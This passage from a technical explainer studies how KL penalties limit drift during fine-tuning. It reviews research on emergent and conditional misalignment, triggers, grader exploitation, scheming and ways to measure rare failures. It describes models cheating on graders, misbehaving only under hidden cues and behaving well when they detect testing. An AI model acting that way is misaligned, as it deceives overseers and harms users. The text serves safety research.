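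In a smaller test, the model learned to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word. It was then trained to reverse the colours for words describing positive emotions, but it reversed them for every other category as well. Adding training examples with a single food word, for instance, corrected the answers for that word but not for other foods. Adding examples with five trigger words from one category often corrected other categories too, but rarely when the five words described negative emotions. These tests added examples to the training data instead of penalising KL, so they are only indirect evidence about how far the penalty's effect spreads to other prompts.

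### Protection across system prompts

An added prompt can also differ from the training prompts only in its system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Every training example had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They added a forward KL penalty toward the original model under the default prompt, which has no added system message. In a second version, called replay, they trained on the original model's responses under the default prompt. The table gives the rate of cheating on held-out tasks.

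| Model | Protection | Training system prompt | Other system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Forward KL | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forward KL | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replay | 86.7% | 25.0% |

The penalty covered one system prompt but also reduced cheating under many others, including requests to act as a detective, a merchant or an angel. Forward KL and replay gave similar results on these prompts, as expected from the equation above. The default prompt itself was only one of the 16 prompts in the last column. The protection was incomplete, since Llama still cheated at a rate of 24.5%.

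Zhao and colleagues showed the limit of this protection more clearly when they trained Llama on risky financial advice, with a trigger such as an arbitrary session number in the system prompt, and tested it on general questions outside finance. Without a penalty, an average of 61% of answers across four kinds of trigger were misaligned when the trigger was present, and 42% when it was absent. Adding the KL penalty under the default prompt cut misalignment without the trigger to 3%, but misalignment with the trigger was still 63%. The prompts added to the penalty did not include the trigger, and the training data encouraged the model to behave differently when it was present.

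The same kind of penalty worked differently in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. They compared no penalty, an ordinary KL penalty on the training prompts, and a penalty only under the default system prompt. Both penalties were reverse KL with a coefficient of 0.05. The results under the training system prompt were:

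| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL on training prompts | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Penalising the KL under a different system prompt almost eliminated cheating on the training prompts too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches the behaviour directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy must first discover it. If the penalty makes cheating rarer under every system prompt, the policy has fewer chances to find the exploit and earn reward for it. With each of the four system prompts tested, applying the penalty under the default prompt also gave accuracy about 3 to 5 points higher than the ordinary penalty did, while the standard deviations between runs were about 1 to 4 points.

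A much weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, still kept the cheating rate at or below 0.7% under these four system prompts. But when the system prompt explained the loophole and told the model to use it, the rate was 7.6%. Larger coefficients reduced this rate but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Choosing the prompts

Research on *function-space regularisation* studies the same choice. This kind of regularisation penalises changes in a network's outputs at selected inputs, called *context points*, rather than the size of its weights. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) defines the distance between two networks as the average squared difference in their outputs over a data distribution, and notes that this average does not cover all possible inputs equally. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) recommends context points that cover the inputs people might plausibly give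 the model. For a general assistant, this would require a broad sample of likely user prompts.

Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested a related method on image classifiers. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and used CIFAR-100, a similar set with different categories, as context points. Their penalty pulls the outputs at the context points toward uncertainty rather than toward an earlier model's answers. They measured how well the classifier's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, which were in neither set. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the score rose from 93.0% without the method to 99.4% with it. The penalty therefore affected inputs outside the context set, but becoming uncertain about all unfamiliar images is a simpler change than preserving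 many separate behaviours.

Zhao and colleagues offer a possible way to choose prompts for language models by measuring internal activations. In 120 fine-tuned models, a learned behaviour generally spread less to other system prompts when, before fine-tuning, activations under the training prompt were further from those under the default prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret this as evidence that the default prompt activates a persona shared across contexts, which would make it a useful prompt to penalise. They caution that the distance predicts only relative differences between training prompts, not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

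A developer can also use broad chat prompts in a separate stage after the new training, as Thinking Machines did. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal company documents lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. Replacing 30% of the documents with chat data kept the score at 79%, but no mixture fully preserved the original score. The company then trained the model from the 30% chat mixture to match the original Qwen3-8B on Tülu 3 chat prompts, using reverse KL on responses generated by the model being trained. Its IFEval score rose to 83%, and its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

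Matching on chat prompts is well suited to restoring instruction following. By comparison, when Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented news stories, its IFEval score fell from 85.5% to 75.5%, and a KL penalty on the stories raised it only to 77.8%. The documents and training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the evidence that a penalty protects an old skill better when its prompts are closer to that skill.

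A broad set of prompts can still neglect a small group within it. Suppose the added set has ten equally large groups, such as medical, legal and political questions. If the KL is 0.01 nats on nine groups and 1 nat on the tenth, the average is only 0.109 nats. The developer could instead penalise the group with the highest average:

$$\lambda\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A_g}[\mathrm{KL}_x]$$

where $A_g$ is the distribution of prompts in group $g$. The penalty would then act on the tenth group until its KL fell to the level of the others. This requires the developer to define the groups in advance and to sample enough prompts from each to estimate its KL. Within each group, the penalty is still an average, with the same weakness on rare and unsampled prompts.

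## Could drift on rare prompts go unnoticed?

Developers can test for drift that the penalty failed to prevent, but only on a small share of the prompts that users will send. Whether they catch drift on a rare prompt depends partly on how the drift spreads. If it fades gradually as prompts become less like the training data, a large change on a rare prompt should also appear on similar prompts, and developers would find it with a varied test. If it appears only on prompts with a particular feature, the model's behavior could look normal on every prompt they test.

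### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a fairly smooth pattern in models with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For testing, they took 2,000 prompts people had sent to chatbots on a public website and kept the 822 that drew a harmful answer from a model instructed to be evil.

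Before fine-tuning, they ran each prompt through the model and recorded the activations in a middle layer. They then used cosine similarity to measure how far these activations were from the average for the training prompts. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Answers to prompts further from the training data therefore tended to change less, and the distances were available before fine-tuning began.

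Li and colleagues measured this correlation across groups of prompts. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out differences between individual prompts. For each model, they reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

Distance stopped being a useful predictor when the prompts differed only in wording. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The harmfulness scores for different versions of a question still had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted which versions would score higher, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12, and it did little better for paraphrases.

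A direction in activation space, fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts, gave correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 for the same changes in wording. But a developer can fit this direction only after testing the fine-tuned model, so a safe answer to one version of a question is weak evidence about another version, even when both are equally far from the training data.

### Type of request and topic

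Two prompts can be similar in topic or in what they ask the model to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of similarity by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a separate model on 4,100 harmful examples, then tested every model on all 12.

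Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task as the training data, and changing the topic made less difference. The training task also affected how much misalignment spread overall. Averaged over all 12 test cells, OLMo-3-7B gave misaligned answers 62.7% of the time after training on harmful tutoring examples and 24.2% after training on harmful summaries. The averages for different training topics ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

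Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves more than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, based on the prompt alone. After fine-tuning, prompts with higher ratings got more misaligned answers.

To control similarity more exactly, they built an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. Each prompt was a sequence of items, and each task was to choose items as the answer. Every task had a normal rule for choosing and an altered one, which stood for misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned the model for ten steps on one task's altered rule in one domain, then measured how much more often it used the altered rules elsewhere.

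| Normal answer | Altered answer | Increase in altered answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First item that occurs once (the trained task) | First item that repeats | 84 to 93 |
| Most frequent item | Least frequent item | 59 to 78 |
| Last item | First item | 28 to 39 |
| First and last items | Middle item | 11 to 21 |
| Majority item, or the last if there is none | First item that isn't the majority, or the first if there is none | About 0 |

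The ranges cover five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. The change therefore appeared in every domain on the trained task, but on only some of the other tasks. The last row is surprising because its rule combines elements of the second and third rows, which both changed substantially. Someone choosing test prompts by apparent similarity would probably have expected the last row to change too.

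In a larger version of the artificial language, Askin and colleagues left two domains out of all training. Fine-tuning on one task still raised the rate of altered answers on that task in those domains by 21 to 37 points. A developer who varies the topics of test prompts but always asks for the same kind of response could therefore misjudge how far a change has spread.

Askin and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment in their natural-language models by training them further on good examples. Good examples from almost any cell brought misalignment on 240 general prompts close to zero, whichever cell had caused it. But misalignment can remain on more specific prompts and go unnoticed when the rate on general prompts is low.

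### Misalignment that depends on a cue

*Conditional misalignment* is misaligned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on helpful, harmless chat mixed with different shares of insecure code. They then asked the eight standard questions 100 times each. In a second test, they added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

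| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding system prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, these models looked almost the same as safe ones, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But with the coding system prompt, more than a fifth of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The behaviour also went beyond anything in the training data, and included harmful advice and support for extreme views.

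The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe, then trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when a question about making money quickly was changed to mention the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

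Askin and colleagues found that topic mattered less than task, but they trained each model only on harmful examples. In the recipe data, fish was the only feature that separated harmful examples from harmless ones, so training encouraged the model to learn that distinction. The prompts on which a model drifts may therefore depend on how the harmful examples differ from the harmless ones, as well as on the harmful examples themselves.

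Dubiński and colleagues found a smaller effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero, but with the coding system prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The exact rate is uncertain because that is only about 10 answers out of 2,400 across three training runs, but the original model gave no misaligned answers.

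In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a case from more realistic reinforcement learning. The models had learned to exploit flaws in their graders and had become broadly misaligned. RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. They called this *context-dependent misalignment*. The prompts used in RLHF were unlike the agentic ones, and the improvement on chat-like prompts only partly carried over to agentic prompts.

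### How far these results apply to a KL penalty

These experiments tested mixtures of data and later rounds of training, but none varied a KL penalty, and Dubiński and colleagues explicitly left KL regularisation out of their study. The closest test of a penalty is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with risky financial advice, in which a penalty under the default system prompt did not prevent misalignment when the trigger was present.

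The cues also came from the training data. A prompt that asks for a Python string resembles the insecure-code examples, so a KL penalty on all the training prompts would cover similar prompts. But if few training prompts contain the cue, the average could still give them little weight.

Reinforcement learning may produce weaker conditional effects than supervised fine-tuning because the policy learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When another model wrote the false answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the same system prompt. When GPT-4.1 wrote the false answers itself, the rate was 11.6%, and none were misaligned under two other system prompts with similar wording. In a related experiment, training on the model's own answers greatly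 reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

### What this means for scheming

A model *schemes* if it behaves well when it detects that people are checking its actions, in order to pursue a different aim when they are not. The KL penalty seems to allow this, because prompts that signal real stakes or no oversight may have very little weight in $D$. For example, training might never include a prompt in which an agent has working bank credentials and nobody reads its logs. A complete change of behaviour on a prompt this rare would add little or nothing to the penalty.

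Models can often detect some of the cues that distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of conversations from traditional test sets as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real user conversations. A policy could therefore respond differently to the two kinds of prompt. But this result is only about recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it.

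The main reply is that the objective does not reward scheming on these prompts either, since an unsampled prompt adds nothing to the expected reward. The missing penalty only permits scheming, so anyone arguing that RLHF will lead to scheming has to identify something else that would cause it.

One possible cause of drift on rare prompts is generalisation from rewarded behaviour. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that they could finish without breaking a rule, but where breaking it earned more reward. Violations became frequent even when these tasks made up a minority of the training data, and they carried over to new tasks. If training rewards violations that a grader misses, the policy could learn to break rules in other situations with weak oversight. The reward would come from sampled prompts, and the behaviour would spread to other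 prompts through shared weights.

Ordinary-looking training data could also cause drift that goes unnoticed. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find 6,575 datasets that read like normal training data but change a model's behaviour in other domains. People who read the data did not expect the changes, though leading language models predicted them better than people did. The searches were designed to find such datasets, so the number is weak evidence of how often they occur by accident.

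A policy that behaves badly only without oversight must detect when oversight is missing. Turner and colleagues' experiments on medical advice suggest that learning such a condition takes larger weights, since the narrow solutions needed larger weights than the general ones. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, the training data favored learning the condition anyway, because it paired harmful examples in one context with harmless ones in another. Scheming could arise in a similar way if training rewarded misconduct in loosely supervised tasks and good conduct in closely checked ones. If $D$ contains no such contrast, the case for expecting scheming depends more on what the model learned before RLHF.

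The KL penalty offers no protection in that last case. If the reference model already behaves differently without oversight, a policy that copies it has a per-prompt KL of zero. Applying the penalty to those prompts would help preserve the behaviour.

### Measuring KL on held-out prompts

The most direct check for drift is to compute the per-prompt KL on *held-out* prompts, which were not used in training. These should differ from the training prompts in task, topic, system prompt and wording, since a random sample from $D$ would lack the same kinds of prompts that $D$ lacks.

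*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tracked drift during fine-tuning by measuring the KL from the original model on the opening messages of 256 ordinary conversations, but only at the first token of the reply. At the end of training, the mean KL was 1.35 for models trained to make their failures easier to forecast and 2.44 for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. On 16 other prompts, the forecast-trained models replied normally 14 to 16 times, about as often as the original model, while the supervised models did so 0 to 9 times. The supervised models' mean KL was less than twice as high, yet most of their replies failed, so developers should read responses as well as measure the KL.

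A low mean KL can also hide large drift on a few prompts. Suppose a developer tests two models on 10,000 held-out prompts. The first has a KL of 0.03 nats on every prompt. The second has 0.01 nats on 9,990 prompts and 20 nats on the other ten. Both have a mean of about 0.03 nats. The second model looks better at the 99th percentile, where its KL is 0.01 nats, but its fifth-largest value is 20 nats, compared with 0.03 for the first. By Markov's inequality, the mean limits how many prompts can have a large KL, but only the upper quantiles show how many do.

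Sampling can also miss drift on a single prompt. If the policy gives a harmful response 1% of the time and the reference model gives it once in a billion times, the KL on that prompt is about 0.15 nats. But a sample of 20 responses has an 82% chance of missing the harmful one, and the summed log-ratios would then indicate no drift. Comparing the two models' full probability distributions at every token is more sensitive, because it can reveal the difference at the point where the harmful response would branch off, even if the sampled response doesn't take that branch.

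A large KL doesn't necessarily mean harm. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for behavioural differences between two models at the tokens where their KL was highest relative to their uncertainty. Its examples are differences in formatting, such as headings in one model's answers and bold text in the other's, and the method found no behavioural differences more interesting than these.

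A list sorted by KL can put a change in formatting above an increase in dangerous advice. If a model's use of headings rises from 10% to 90%, the KL is 1.76 nats. If its rate of dangerous advice rises from 0.1% to 5%, the KL is only 0.15 nats.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a method that compares a model's written responses before and after a change, describes the differences in plain language, and tests each description statistically. It reliably found changes that they had planted. It reported no difference when the change did not concern the prompts in the test set, which avoids false alarms but also means that it can miss drift on other prompts.

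Developers can also scale up the learned weight change, as Turner and colleagues did, to expose drift too weak to appear in a normal sample. They still need to test a prompt on which the scaled change has a visible effect.

### What a test with no failures shows

Suppose a developer draws $n$ prompts at random, samples one response to each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

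$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if none of $n$ sampled responses fails, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean responses, the bound is one in 1,000, so a service that receives 10 million prompts a day could still produce up to 10,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean responses.

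The same rule applies to the largest per-prompt KL in a sample. If the highest value among 3,000 random held-out prompts is 0.5 nats, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about one prompt in 1,000 has a higher KL. The rule does not limit how high the KL on those prompts could be.

Medical researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The sample size is then the size of the subgroup. If only 30 of the 3,000 test prompts contain signs of a lack of oversight, finding no failures puts an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate for such prompts. If the test contains no such prompts, it gives no upper limit for them.

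The result also depends on how reliably the test detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 tests with no detected failures doubles to about one in 500.

Tests on random prompts can easily miss conditional misalignment. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a cue is present and never otherwise, and one user prompt in 1,000 contains the cue. The model would then give a misaligned answer to about one prompt in 4,500, and a test of 1,000 random prompts would have an 80% chance of finding none. A developer who knew the cue would probably find the problem within 20 attempts, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that people who don't know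 the harmful training data are unlikely to guess the cue. In one of their experiments, even system prompts that forbade the trained behaviour sometimes triggered it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Tests can reveal more if they measure how close each prompt came to producing a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single response per prompt can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but over 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them.

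They reduced the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, then sampled responses from that version. They weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose half the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful responses for the original model is then $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000.

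Angell and colleagues could estimate harmful-response rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful response. Ordinary rewording of a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude, much like the rewordings that Li and colleagues tested. A low estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to another. However, Angell and colleagues could use estimates from a set of requests to predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

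Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they measured the probability $p$ of an unwanted response. They assumed that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows:

$$-\log\big(-\log Q_p(n)\big)=\frac{\log n-b}{|a|}$$

Here $Q_p(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to the ten riskiest test prompts. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q_p(n)$ by the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 gives an unwanted response 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time, that factor is two-thirds, and the forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

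Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Their method can extrapolate to rarer prompts from a population it has sampled, but it cannot predict behaviour on a separate group of prompts that the sample leaves out. If failures occur only with a particular cue, even the riskiest test prompts without that cue may not reveal them. Developers could try the same extrapolation on the upper quantiles of per-prompt KL, but Jones and colleagues tested it only on the probabilities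 of specific behaviours.

OpenAI tests new models before release on prompts that are closer to actual use. It takes recent user conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write another. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models and compared the predicted rates of 20 unwanted behaviours with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were around a factor of ten. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the test conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real traffic.

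This can reveal drift on many prompts outside $D$, because users choose the prompts. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Users may also send new kinds of prompts when a model becomes more capable, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

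Adversarial tests search for failures, so their results usually can't be used to estimate how common those failures are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to find rare failures and also estimate their probability. They define a distribution over prompts, sample from it, and keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour. They then generate variations on these and repeat the process with a higher threshold. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000, which can take far fewer evaluations than direct sampling.

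Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long responses and how often ten of those models repeat themselves, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. The researchers therefore use the results to compare models on a common set of prompts, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.
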